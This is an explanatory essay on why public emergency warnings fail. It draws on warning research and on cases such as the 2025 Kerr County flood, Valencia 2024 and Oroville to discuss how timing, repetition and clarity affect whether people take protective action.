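# Why warnings are ignored: timing, repetition and clarity in emergencies, and in warnings about AI

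## What a warning is and how people respond to one

Governments warn the public of floods, storms, fires, chemical leaks and other dangers that people can escape if they act in time. Many people who receive a warning act late or do nothing. Social scientists have studied the reasons since the 1950s, when the US National Academy of Sciences started a research programme on disasters. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. They estimated that US officials issued a public emergency warning at least once a day on average, most often for an event that threatened only a few dozen people. People usually react to a warning first by looking for more information, and Mileti and Sorensen rejected the popular belief that the public either panics or obeys at once.

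An alert is a signal that draws attention to a danger, such as a siren or a phone tone. A warning is a message that tells people what the danger is, whom it threatens, when it will arrive and what to do. The fastest channels often carry the least information, and Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, give the mechanical siren as an example. Someone who hears a siren learns that something is wrong but has to find out elsewhere whether to go down to the basement or drive out of town. Phone messages can do both jobs. The short texts sent by the US Wireless Emergency Alerts system are warnings in this sense, although the system calls them alerts. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a 2016 rule raised the limit on these texts from 90 to 360 characters.

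### From detection to delivery

Several people shape a flood warning before residents hear it. Forecasters watch rainfall and river levels and predict where and when the water will rise. They inform local emergency managers, who use the forecast to estimate likely losses and decide whether these justify a warning. In the United States, a mayor or county executive usually decides whether to advise evacuation. The managers then choose the wording and the channels. If the system works well, they also watch how the public reacts and correct the next message.

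Mileti and Sorensen divide this chain into detection, management and response. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) lists four components: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, dissemination of the warning, and preparedness to respond. Different organisations often run these components. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* is the UN's plan to extend warning systems to everyone. Under it, the World Meteorological Organization leads on detection, the International Telecommunication Union on dissemination, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparedness.

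A warning can fail before it reaches the public. People who detect hazards have delayed predictions because they feared being wrong, or have phrased them in terms that emergency managers could not use. Mileti and Sorensen imagine a local sheriff who must use figures on population or individual doses to decide whether to sound a siren for a chemical release, and who may not know the difference. In a nuclear accident, plant staff detect the fault, but city, county or state officials normally decide whether to warn the public. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, point out that the accident itself may have cut the telephone line between them.

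Relatives, neighbours and individual police officers also pass on their own versions of a warning. These versions reach people whom official channels miss, but they sometimes contradict what officials have said.

### From hearing to acting

Mileti and Sorensen describe the receiver's response as a sequence. The person hears the warning, interprets it, judges whether it is true, judges whether it applies to them, decides what to do, and then does it or fails to.

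Planners cannot assume that people will even hear a warning. A strong wind or a noisy air conditioner can drown out a siren, and people who never really listen to the television may miss a broadcast. In this literature, "understanding" refers to the meaning a person attaches to the words, whether or not the sender intended it. One resident pictures a flood as a high wall of water and another as ankle-high runoff. Some people take a 50 per cent probability to mean that an event is nearly certain, and others that it is unlikely. Whether people believe a warning depends on its source and content. It may also depend on earlier false alarms, although Mileti and Sorensen considered that effect unproven for warnings in general.

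In the next step, called personalising, people conclude that the warning applies to them. People who understand and believe a warning may still do nothing because they think it is meant for someone else. Even a family that has firmly decided to leave and is ready to go may stay to look for a missing pet.

People tend to follow this order, but they sometimes skip steps. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates to miss school and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists. Neither has to believe in the danger to leave. People also go through the sequence again whenever they receive new information, so what looks like one response is usually the result of several decisions.

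### Milling

Most people who receive a warning check it before acting on it. They phone relatives, try another channel, look out of the window or watch what the neighbours are doing. Researchers call this milling. It is a main cause of response delay, the time between receiving a warning and starting a protective action such as leaving or taking shelter.

According to the National Academies, milling occurs whatever the hazard, the delivery technology or the source of the warning. It happens because most people assume they are safe and have to give up that assumption before they act. A warning is only a few words long, often about a kind of event they have never lived through, and is seldom enough to change their minds. Mileti and Sorensen write of an information void, meaning that people in an emergency want more information than the message contains. Too much information rarely overwhelms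 them. A faster channel delivers the message sooner but does not supply the missing information.

Online comments about Typhoon Ragasa in China are a recent example of the same behaviour. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* reports that during the warning phase, some users asked when the storm would make landfall, how strong the winds would be and whether work would stop, while others advised people in low-lying areas to leave. The commenters chose to post, and some may have been far from the storm, so the study cannot show what share of the people at risk milled.

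Milling may be universal, but its length varies. Mileti and Sorensen found that people check more when they have more time before impact and when they feel personally at risk. People check less when they have received several warnings, when the first one was specific, and when they already know the hazard. Checking takes time, but it helps people understand and believe the warning. Families also delay their response because they tend to wait until they are together, which can mean fetching children from school or waiting for someone to come home from work. They then need time to pack, buy fuel and secure the house.

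### The Protective Action Decision Model

Lindell and Perry's model largely overlaps with the older sequence, but it makes explicit how people judge the action that the warning recommends.

The model starts from environmental cues, social cues and warnings. Environmental cues are sights, smells and sounds of the danger itself. They can be unmistakable, like the roar of a tornado, or easy to misread, like the sea drawing back before a tsunami. Ionising radiation gives none. Social cues come from other people's behaviour, such as neighbours loading a car. None of these inputs has any effect until the person has received it, paid attention to it and understood it. Lindell and Perry regard these three pre-decision processes as largely automatic.

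The information that reaches people shapes three core perceptions. The first is of the threat, above all the chance that it will kill or injure them or their family, damage their property or disrupt their daily life. The second is of the possible protective actions, namely whether they work and how much money, time, effort, skill and help from others they require. The third is of the stakeholders, meaning the authorities, scientists, news media, employers and other households involved. It covers how expert and trustworthy they seem and who is responsible for protecting whom. People on the coast can therefore accept everything officials say about a hurricane and still stay home because they think the roads are more dangerous than the house.

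Circumstances then help or hinder people in carrying out their decision. They search for more information, take protective action, or try to manage their own fear, and new cues and messages start the process again. People may comply immediately, without going through this process, if the source is highly credible or powerful. For other sources, Lindell and Perry argue, each stage that the message neglects leaves more ambiguity, so people search longer and may not stop until it is too late to finish the protective action. They conclude that poor responses come more often from inadequate information than from faulty reasoning.

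Some parts of the model have better support than others. Most studies have found that perceived risk predicts evacuation, but some have found no relation between perceived risk and longer-term precautions, such as preparing a house for an earthquake. The cost and effort of a precaution have shown only small, statistically insignificant effects, perhaps because researchers mostly asked about cheap ones. Later authors have also found gaps in the model. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* describes it as deliberately general about how people seek, avoid and verify information, which is where milling takes place. *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model* notes that the model needs adapting to Australian bushfires, where residents must choose between staying and leaving.

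### What "ignored" can mean

An official who complains that the public ignored a warning may be describing any of several failures. Work by Mileti and Sorensen and by Lindell and Perry together includes an example of each.

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The warning did not reach the person | An English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings for Saragosa, Texas, where residents listened to Spanish-language stations |
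| The person received it but did not understand it | The message gives a radiation dose in millirem |
| The person understood it but did not believe it | Members of a minority distrust information from the majority's authorities |
| The person believed it but thought that it concerned others | Residents do not know that their home lies in the risk area |
| The person accepted it but could not act on it | The household has no car, or no money for a hotel |
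| The person acted too late | The search for information used up the time for leaving |

The remedies have little in common. Better wording would not have helped the listeners in Saragosa, and an earlier warning does not provide transport for people without cars. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*, a study of Bangladesh, uses the stages of Lindell and Perry's model to examine whether people stay away from shelters because they underestimate the risk, distrust the warning or dislike the shelter.

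At least one well-known case fits none of the rows. Harry Truman, a resident near Mount St. Helens who shared the president's name, received the warnings, believed the volcano would erupt, and refused to leave. Staying can also be correct. When Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989, thousands of people evacuated, thousands sheltered at home, and thousands did nothing. Mileti and Sorensen judged that, for the most part, each group had done the right thing for its location.

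### How researchers know

Much of the evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from surveys and interviews after disasters. These cover real decisions, but people answer from memory, knowing how things turned out, and those who died are left out. Mileti and Peek report that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83 per cent of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. This figure does not show how many would have stayed if the information had been clear.

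Experiments with hypothetical messages are better at isolating a cause. A researcher can show one group a text that states the time until impact, show another group the same text without that detail, and attribute the difference in answers to the wording. But the participants are in no danger, and they report only what they intend to do. In an Australian study reviewed in *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication* (Bradley, McFarland and Clarke, 2014), 94.1 per cent of people said by telephone that they would isolate themselves in an influenza pandemic, and 97.5 per cent said so after hearing a short script about pandemics. Agreement was already so high that the script could add little, and nobody in the study had to stay at home.

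Traffic counts and phone-location records show when people moved, without relying on what people remember doing or say they would do. They do not show who received the warning or how they interpreted it, so a household that rightly sheltered at home looks the same in the data as one that never heard the warning.

Controlled trials of warnings are very rare, partly because, as *Avoid All the Competitive Ones* observes, nobody can plan or replicate a disaster. Bradley and colleagues searched for studies of disaster communication from 2000 onwards and found 27. Two were randomised trials, and neither tested an actual warning. One compared discussion groups with written information as ways to get Latino residents of Los Angeles County to prepare for disasters. The other was cluster-randomised, meaning that it assigned whole groups instead of individuals, and used a computer game about earthquakes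 with college students.

The older syntheses inherit these weaknesses. Mileti and Sorensen wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had measured all the factors in their model together, and they declined to call the model scientific fact. Agreement among later reviews is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the reviews are not fully independent. *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti* reports that many colleagues regarded Mileti as the world's foremost expert on the subject. He co-wrote both the 1990 and the 2000 review, and the National Academies cite the 1990 review for their list of what a message should contain.

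### Where the three criteria come from

Three obvious questions to ask after a warning fails are whether it came in time, whether officials repeated it and whether it was unambiguous. These questions are drawn from a longer list and are not an official standard. Mileti and Sorensen sort the influences on the sender's side into four groups: the message, the channels, the frequency and the source. Repetition falls under frequency. Being unambiguous covers several qualities of the message, chiefly that it is specific, clear and consistent. Timeliness has no group of its own and depends mainly on detection and management, where officials gain or lose lead time, the interval between the issue of a warning and the arrival of the danger.

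The selection of timing, repetition and clarity leaves out the credibility of the source, the number of channels, the accuracy of the message and everything about the people who receive it. It plainly shares only timeliness with UNDRR's formula, "authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable". *Creating effective flood warnings*, a review of research on floods, lists 21 elements of a warning's content, format and channel, and the strength of the evidence varies between them.

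Recent work gives more weight to factors the selection omits. *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All*, published in January 2026 by the Global Disaster Preparedness Center (GDPC), a Red Cross and Red Crescent resource centre, draws on 15 studies in 14 countries, all of which GDPC had supported. It lists trust, inclusion and the ability to act alongside technical capacity, and GDPC calls the inclusive involvement of communities in building a system the strongest predictor of its success. This is consistent with the sequence from hearing to acting, but it puts more emphasis on whether people believe a warning and have the means to follow it, and on work that must be done long before any warning goes out.

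The ranking deserves caution. In *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems*, written for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Kumah says that no systematic review has yet combined the evidence on how well warning systems work, which components matter and what hinders them. The foundation has begun such a review, and its call for studies ran until the end of March 2026.

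## Late warnings: how much time people need and where it is lost

A warning is timely if the person who receives it can still finish the protective action before the danger arrives. For one person, the condition is:

lead time > delivery time + response delay + action time

Delivery time runs from when officials issue the warning until it reaches the person. Action time is how long the protective action takes once started, for example the drive to higher ground. If delivery takes 10 minutes, the response delay is 30 minutes and the drive takes 15, a household needs 55 minutes. A lead time of 106 minutes would leave it 51 to spare, but with 26 minutes it would be 29 short, and the water would arrive while the family was still packing. The 55 minutes are invented, but both lead times are estimates from a flood in Texas in July 2025, for two places about 9.5 miles apart on the same river.

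How much warning people need depends on the danger and how they respond to it. Walking down to a basement takes a minute or two, while clearing a stretch of coast can take more than a day. People can need less time if they choose a quicker action, such as climbing to an upper floor instead of driving away.

All these times differ from person to person. If half the households in a town need less than 55 minutes and half need more, a lead time of 55 minutes leaves half in danger. Modellers therefore use curves that show what share of the population has received the warning, or has begun to act, after a given time. In *Modeling Emergency Warning Systems for Disaster Reduction*, Sorensen (2015) drew best-case and worst-case curves for three stages: deciding to warn, spreading the warning and starting to act. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *HEC-LifeSim Life Loss Estimation Technical Reference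 Manual* (2020) explains how engineers use such curves to estimate how many people a dam or levee failure would kill.

### How a warning spreads

In 1988 Rogers and Sorensen, who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, published an equation for delivery that later models have built on. It combines two processes. Officials broadcast the warning to everyone they can reach, and people who have received it tell others. Koll, Lindell and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency Warning Dissemination in a Multiplex Social Network*, call these processes broadcast and contagion. The equation is:

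dn/dt = k·a₁(N − n) + (1 − k)·a₂·n(N − n)

Here n is the share of people who have the warning at time t, and N is the largest share it can reach. The weight k sets how much broadcast contributes relative to contagion, and a₁ and a₂ set the speed of each. At the start, when nobody has the warning, the broadcast term is at its largest and the contagion term is near zero, because nobody can pass the warning on yet. The contagion term peaks when half the reachable people have the warning.

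In an invented example, the broadcast reaches 2 per cent of the remaining people each minute (k·a₁ = 0.02), (1 − k)·a₂ is 0.05, and N is everyone. Broadcast alone then reaches 18 per cent of people after 10 minutes, 45 per cent after 30 and 70 per cent after an hour. Adding contagion raises these figures to 22, 67 and 95 per cent. Word of mouth therefore helps a great deal if people have an hour, but hardly at all if they have ten minutes.

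In practice N is less than everyone, and it changes with the time of day. *Diffusion of emergency warning*, an Oak Ridge paper, set a ceiling for each technology based on where people were likely to be at a given hour. In its simulations, a single technology was adequate when the public had as much as an hour, and automatic telephone calls gave similar coverage in about 30 minutes. Very fast or very close dangers required sirens combined with either telephone calls or radios that a signal switches on. The researchers estimated the ceilings by judgement. One measurement comes from Nanticoke, Pennsylvania, inside the siren zone of a nuclear plant, where 76.5 per cent of the people polled had heard the sirens in a test just before noon on a July day in 1986.

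According to Koll and colleagues, people may also fail to pass a warning on because they are busy getting their own household ready, have no way to contact others, or doubt the information. In their simulations of two coastal communities in Oregon, most people eventually received the warning once the probability of passing it on exceeded about 1 to 5 per cent. This threshold was lower when the first broadcast reached more people. But the warning may still arrive too late if a tsunami starts just offshore.

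D'Arienzo, Di Paolo and colleagues (2020) applied the Bass model, a closely related equation from marketing research, to two 1987 railway accidents in Pennsylvania, one in Pittsburgh and the other in Confluence, a town of 986 people. In Confluence, volunteers began knocking on doors at about 4:30 a.m., and officials said everyone was out within 45 minutes. Larger places take longer. In *Warning and evacuation*, Sorensen and Mileti (1988) concluded from studies of many evacuations that emergency systems can usually get a warning out in about three to four hours.

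Mobile phones have not obviously removed this delay. In February 2017 erosion threatened the emergency spillway of Oroville Dam in California, and officials told people downstream to leave. The spillway held, so researchers could survey residents in their homes. Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, found that modern channels worked more slowly than some researchers and emergency managers had thought, and that social media played a minor part. Between 86 and 89 per cent of people received a warning that day, most of them within six hours of the first announcement. The area was rural or small-town, and news of the damaged dam had circulated for days, so these figures may not hold for a large city or a sudden flood.

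### How long people take to start

After the first warning, most Oroville evacuees spent another two to three hours milling and getting ready before they left. About two-thirds of the population evacuated. Sorensen and Mileti were surprised that people in the county nearest the dam had not moved faster. In an example curve from the US Army Corps of Engineers' *emergency planning data*, half the population acts within eight minutes of a first alert. A planner who used that curve for Oroville would have badly overestimated how many people could escape a fast flood.

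How people hear a warning also affects how long they take to leave. Focus on Floods summarises a statistical study of a 1987 fire at a metal plant in Nanticoke, which threatened to burn toxic chemicals. People left much faster after a personal warning, but officials take longer to deliver warnings that way.

Few people leave at night, which also reduces the time available. A survey cited in the Corps manual found that before Hurricane Floyd in 1999, 61 per cent of residents left between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. on the Tuesday and another 31 per cent during daylight on the Wednesday. Hardly anyone left during the night in between, so part of the two days of lead time went largely unused.

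### Time lost before the warning

Lead time is only what remains after somebody has noticed the danger, told the responsible agency and waited for its decision. At Oroville, state geologists saw the erosion nearing the emergency spillway at about 2 p.m. They watched it and collected information, which they took to the incident command centre at about 3 p.m. The Butte County sheriff found out half an hour later, when he overheard staff there asking whether the sheriff knew. He issued an evacuation warning at 4:21 p.m. Officials in Yuba City, farther downstream, learned of the danger at 4:30 p.m. and warned their residents at 6:49 p.m., nearly five hours after the geologists saw the erosion.

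Sorensen and Mileti traced the slow decisions to poor preparation. The agencies lacked hazard maps, planning scenarios, message templates and independent backup channels, and they had not drilled enough. In the Corps manual's model, the probability that an agency issues its warning within t minutes of learning of the danger is 1 − e^(−a·t^b), where analysts set a and b from a questionnaire about how well the agency has prepared. The model is based partly on 70 chemical accidents and partly on managers' guesses about what they would do in a hypothetical case.

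Warning time varied widely in earlier dam failures. At Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, workers noticed slightly muddy leakage at 7 a.m., the decision to call the sheriff came at about 10:43, and the crest collapsed at 11:55. At Canyon Lake in South Dakota in 1972, officials decided to evacuate about six minutes before the dam failed. Nobody was on duty at Kelly Barnes Dam in Georgia when it broke at 1:30 a.m. in November 1977, and people downstream received no warning.

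### Kerr County, Texas, 4 July 2025

The Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County before dawn on a holiday weekend. The times below come from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The Weather Service sends a flash flood warning for an area including Hunt to phones, broadcasters and weather radios |
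| About 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:33 | The Weather Service forecasts moderate river flooding at Kerrville, but this type of warning does not go to phones, broadcasters or weather radios |
| 3:39 to 3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office without success |
| 4:03 | Forecasters upgrade the warning for Hunt to a flash flood emergency |
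| 4:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office |
| 5:10 | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.52 feet |
| 5:34 | The first phone warning for the river at Kerrville goes out |
| About 6:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator |

The Weather Service's goal for flash floods is a lead time of 65 minutes. It estimated its lead time at 106 minutes for Hunt and 26 minutes for Kerrville. Lead times met the goal at four of the county's six river gauges and missed it at Kerrville. The sixth gauge had no usable data.

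The 106 minutes gave people less usable time than it might seem, because they began at 1:14 a.m., when most people were asleep, and some phones had no signal or had alerts switched off. There was no gauge from which to calculate a lead time for people upstream of Hunt on the river's South Fork, including those at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. Raymond Howard, a councilman in nearby Ingram, told the Texas Tribune a week after the flood that he had disregarded the first warning, got up to check the radar after the second, and found water in the road when the third arrived. If those were the phone alerts of 1:14, 3:35 and 4:03, nearly three hours passed before he started to leave. He survived, and woke neighbours on his way out.

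At Kerrville the river warning came at 3:33, almost two and a half hours before the flood, but the phone warning came only 26 minutes before it. People could learn of the earlier warning only from sources such as the Weather Service website, social media or alerts they had signed up for.

The unanswered calls mattered because forecasters wanted reports from the ground on the river above Hunt. Without these, they based the 4:03 upgrade on radar and rain gauges. Six of the local forecast office's 27 posts were vacant, including that of the meteorologist who normally maintains contact with local officials. Staff told the inspectors that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, alerts or support for the county.

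The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, objected to the comparison with the 65-minute goal. It said the goal applies to the average of all flash flood warnings because individual storms vary too much to judge one by one. For 2 to 6 July, the office averaged 99.09 minutes over 43 flash floods. An average is a reasonable way to grade forecasters, but it does not describe what residents experienced. The mean of 106 and 26 minutes is 66, which would meet the goal even though Kerrville's 26 minutes was less than half the target. The Office of Inspector General also objected to relying on the average and reported each gauge separately. It did not evaluate whether 65 minutes is enough.

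The reported death toll varies with the date and the area covered. A week after the flood, The Texas Tribune reported more than 250 people dead or missing. As of September 2025, at least 135 people had died. Kerr County accounted for 117 of those deaths, including 37 children, and two people were still missing there. News reports gave the total as 136 in July 2026 and 139 in August 2026.

### The same region a year later

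In July 2026 the Guadalupe flooded again. At Comfort, downstream of Kerrville, it rose to about 37 feet, slightly higher than in 2025. By 17 July officials had confirmed two deaths across the region, those of a driver in Uvalde County and a person swept away in a recreational vehicle in Kerr County.

Local warning had changed a great deal since the 2025 flood. The river authority had installed six sirens in Kerr County and used three. Keller and Boone (2026), in *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems*, found that the county had sent four wireless alerts and the city of Kerrville one, whereas local officials had sent none in 2025. Crews used a new online dashboard of rainfall and river levels to plan evacuations and close bridges. The Weather Service said it had issued warnings the same way as before. Kerrville's mayor said the new information had saved lives "without a doubt".

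He may be right, but the two floods were too different for the death tolls to prove it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the 2026 rain fell over several days and often in daylight, with lighter spells in which forecasters could watch the rivers. In 2025, 7 to 12 inches had fallen mostly within three hours, at night, near the river's source. In 2026 the heaviest rain in the Kerr County area fell farther downstream, and the river stayed much lower where the 2025 damage had been worst. It was not a holiday weekend, so there were probably fewer visitors. Residents remembered the previous July and took the alerts more seriously. Each of these differences would have reduced deaths even without sirens.

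Some people still received no official warning in time. Keller and Boone found no wireless alerts from agencies in Uvalde County, which the flood hit hard. A woman in Batesville slept through several calls from a friend because her phone was on do-not-disturb. *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) describes a man near Comfort who checked the new dashboard at midnight, was reassured and went to bed. A neighbour who had also woken him in 2025 phoned at about 4 a.m. and told him to get out.

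### Valencia, 29 October 2024

During the October 2024 floods in the Spanish region of Valencia, more than 12 hours passed between the public weather warning and the mass phone warning. Spain's state meteorological agency, AEMET, issued a red warning for extreme rain, its highest level, shortly after 7:30 a.m. The regional government's emergency committee met at 5 p.m. At 8:11 p.m. it sent a message to mobile phones across the province, telling people to avoid travelling. Water had already been running through several towns for hours. A year later, the official count stood at 229 deaths in the province.

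The judge in Catarroja who opened a criminal investigation concluded in 2025 that the phone message came late and its content was mistaken. She placed two former regional emergency officials under investigation, but her conclusions are not a verdict. The regional government blamed national agencies for giving it too little information about the rivers.

AEMET warned of dangerous rain over a wide area, but a resident of a town where little rain fell had no particular reason to expect a flood from the hills. People there needed a warning that a flood was coming down their own watercourse, and for many of them that warning came after the water had arrived. Their lead time was therefore negative, not the twelve and a half hours counted from AEMET's warning.

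### Why officials wait

Mileti and Sorensen rejected the belief, common among officials, that warnings cause panic. They held that panic occurs only in rare conditions, when people in a closed space face immediate death and cannot all get out in time. Someone at home with a flood warning is seldom in that position. When residents near Oroville learned that a dam upstream might fail, they packed, locked up and helped others prepare, and about a third never left. People sometimes leave without being asked, as thousands did at Three Mile Island, and this can block roads. But these unnecessary departures are not panic, and withholding information is a poor way to prevent them.

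Officials have a better reason for wanting to be certain before they order an evacuation. A county that ordered people to leave whenever it started raining would give them the most time to get out, but many of the evacuations would be unnecessary. In 2025, local officials in Kerr County said that they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations. Their fear of false alarms was enough to delay a decision, whether or not false alarms really weaken later responses.

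Officials who wait to learn more about a danger leave people less time to escape it, and the effect can be estimated. In an invented example, 1,000 people live below a dam that engineers think has a 20 per cent chance of failing tonight. In two hours an inspection will either clear the dam or raise the chance to 60 per cent. If officials warn now, 900 people can get out in time. If they wait for the inspection, only 250 can. Warning now therefore gets an average of 180 people out of the path of a real flood (20 per cent of 900), compared with 50 if officials wait. However, waiting spares the town an evacuation if the inspection clears the dam, which has a two-in-three chance of happening.

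Evacuation is also sure to be expensive and disruptive, even when the danger is uncertain. In Pittsburgh in 1987, officials planned a precautionary evacuation for 1 p.m. on the day after the derailment, so that crews could lift a leaking tank car. Shortly after midnight, an inspection found that the car was getting worse, and officials moved the evacuation forward to 1:30 a.m. Between 14,000 and 16,000 people had to leave, and the order stood for 15 hours. About 25 people needed treatment for irritated eyes and throats over the whole accident. The evacuation would have been easy to justify if the tank had failed overnight, but officials have to decide before they know whether that will happen.

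Some officials act early. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* compared when US local governments issued evacuation warnings with when the National Hurricane Center issued its notices. Nearly 30 per cent acted before the Center's hurricane warning, and only 5 per cent waited more than 25 hours after it. Most decisions fell within a 40-hour window. However, hurricanes give officials days to decide, while a flash flood can leave them too little time to convene a committee.

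### Tornadoes and the limits of extra time

Tornadoes provide the best statistics on whether longer lead times save lives, because the United States has so many tornadoes. In *WSR-88D Radar, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2005), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes before and after the Weather Service installed Doppler radar at its local offices. The share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35 to 60 per cent, and the average lead time rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. After allowing for the strength and path of each tornado, Simmons and Sutter found that expected deaths were 45 per cent lower and expected injuries 40 per cent lower. They could not attribute the whole improvement to the extra four minutes, because the share of tornadoes with a warning had also risen.

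Their later study, *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), examined the effect of lead time. Warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40 per cent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes. At longer lead times, deaths were higher than for tornadoes with no warning.

Long warnings probably do not kill people. The result for deaths depends on a handful of very deadly tornadoes, and forecasters tend to spot the largest and longest-lasting ones furthest in advance, which statistical controls for strength may not fully correct for. The benefit may level off simply because people need only a limited amount of time. Someone with a basement can reach it within a minute or two of receiving and checking the warning, so more minutes add little protection. Some people may even use the extra time to drive away, and being in a car during a tornado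 is dangerous. But residents of mobile homes may have to travel to a shelter, and a twentieth minute could still determine whether they get there.

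## Repeated warnings: why hearing it once is rarely enough

Most people check a warning before they act on it, and the next one often arrives while they are still checking. Raymond Howard, the councilman in Ingram, Texas, started to leave only after his third warning.

Officials can repeat a warning by resending the same message, by sending it through several channels, such as phones, television and sirens, or by issuing updates. Resending helps people who were asleep or not listening the first time, and it shows everyone else that the danger has not passed. Extra channels reach people whom one channel would miss. They also confirm the warning, so someone who gets a text message and then hears the same instruction on the radio has less reason to phone a neighbour to check. Officials can use updates to tell people how the danger has changed, for example that a flood now threatens more streets.

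Mileti and Sorensen thought it was hard to give people at risk too many warnings, because people want to hear from officials even when there is little new to report. People also need several messages to absorb everything they want to know. A radio station can announce that it will repeat the warning every fifteen minutes unless it has news. Listeners then know when they will next hear something official, which Mileti and Sorensen expected to reduce rumours and increase confidence in the warning.

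A text message and a radio announcement from the same office rely on the same forecast, so hearing both does not make the warning more likely to be true. People may still feel surer after the second message, and in a real flood that helps them leave sooner.

### How many people extra channels reach

Suppose that a warning reaches 60 per cent of a town by phone, 50 per cent by television and 30 per cent by siren, and that receiving it through one channel does not affect the chance of receiving it through another. The share who miss all three is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14, so 86 per cent of the town receive the warning at least once. Across the whole town, 41 per cent receive it through exactly one channel, 36 per cent through two and 9 per cent through all three. The 45 per cent who receive it through two or more get some confirmation without looking for it.

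This calculation doesn't hold when one failure can disable several channels at once. If a power cut disables the televisions and phone masts, and only the sirens have batteries, the share of people who hear any warning falls from 86 to 30 per cent. With a one-in-five chance of such a cut, the average reach is about 75 per cent, but in any one storm the warning would reach either 86 or 30 per cent of the town.

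Channels can also overlap when all the equipment works. Mileti and Sorensen note that radio reaches few people late at night and that television is a poor channel while people sleep, so the same people miss both. In the extreme case, everyone who hears the siren also watches television, and everyone who watches television also gets the phone message. Each channel still reaches as many people as before, so 140 messages still get through for every 100 residents, but they reach only 60 people instead of the 86 they would reach if the channels were independent.

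Resending a warning by phone does not reach people whose phones stay off. Suppose a quarter of residents have their phones off all night and each message reaches 80 per cent of the others. The first message reaches 60 per cent of all residents, the second raises the total to 72 per cent, and further messages cannot raise it above 75. If each message instead had an independent 60 per cent chance of reaching any resident, two messages would reach 84 per cent. A volunteer who knocks on doors could reach the quarter whose phones are off.

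An extra warning channel is most useful if it fails for different reasons than the existing channels do. Mileti and Sorensen suggested that planners list the groups in an area, such as apartment residents, hospital patients and drivers, and choose channels for each group and hazard. Tone-alert radios switch on when they receive a broadcast signal. They work around the clock, and some have backup batteries.

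### Rapid City and the studies behind the advice

Some of the evidence that repeating warnings works comes from the 1972 flood in Rapid City, South Dakota, in which the Canyon Lake dam failed. Officials had detected the heavy rain and the rising creek, but those estimating the size of the flood did not know that a natural dam in a canyon above the city had broken. So warnings came late, and officials were unsure what to tell people to do.

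In *Communication in Crisis*, Mileti and Beck (1975) studied how residents responded to warnings. According to the summary by Mileti and Sorensen, residents who were warned more often believed the warning more, felt more personally at risk, and took more protective action. People who had confirmed the warning were also more likely to believe it.

Other researchers found the same pattern. Mileti and Sorensen list nine studies, published between 1954 and 1981, in which more frequent warnings were associated with more protective action. They also list 13 in which more frequent warnings were associated with greater belief in the warning, and none that found the opposite for either action or belief.

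The list shows the direction of each relationship but not its size, so the evidence may be weaker than this agreement suggests. Four lead authors, including Mileti, account for ten of the 13 studies of belief. The most obvious benefit of repeating a warning is that more people hear it, but the list includes no study of this. Mileti and Sorensen cite evidence on how using multiple channels affects hearing, understanding and belief, but none on how it affects protective action. They cite 25 studies in which people took more protective action when warnings were more specific. Counting studies is a crude way to judge evidence, but the case for specific warnings seems better supported than the case for repeated ones.

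### Whether repetition makes people act

Officials send more warnings when an event is worse, and people are more likely to evacuate in a worse event anyway. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people live beside the river and 1,000 on a hill. The riverside residents receive three warnings each and 80 per cent of them leave, because they can see the water. The hill residents receive one warning each and 20 per cent leave. A survey of the town would find that people who received three warnings were four times as likely to evacuate as those who received one, even if the second and third warnings had changed nobody's mind.

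People also receive more warnings as the danger gets closer. The National Academies report that people take protective action faster when they have less time left, and are more likely to act when they can see signs of the hazard. There was already water in the road when Howard got his third warning, so it is unclear from his story whether the warning or the water made him leave.

Concern can itself cause repetition, because people who are already worried may listen to the radio, call the sheriff and check their phones, and so hear more warnings. Memory can add to the error, since someone who evacuated has reason to remember a series of warnings, while someone who stayed may have forgotten all but one. The surveys could also understate the effect of repetition, because people who leave after the first warning may be out of the area before the third. On balance they probably overstate it, but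 nobody can tell by how much from surveys alone.

A better test would vary the number of messages at random. Officials could do this with reminders during a heatwave, when the danger builds over days and the reminders only supplement the original warning, but it would be unethical to withhold a second warning from half the people below a failing dam.

Resending a warning can still help someone who slept through the first message. It is less clear whether a second message helps people who received the first and did nothing.

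### Warnings of aftershocks

Aftershock warnings raise a different problem because they reach people who have already been through the disaster. Before the Loma Prieta earthquake of 17 October 1989 in California, research on warnings had mostly examined the period before a disaster. According to the grant record on Grantome, a database of research grants, researchers planned to mail questionnaires for the aftershock study to 800 households in San Francisco, which had many news media, and Santa Cruz, which had few.

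Comparing the two places could show whether people respond differently when they have more sources of warning. But Santa Cruz was also much closer to the epicentre, so any difference in response could come from what residents had just experienced.

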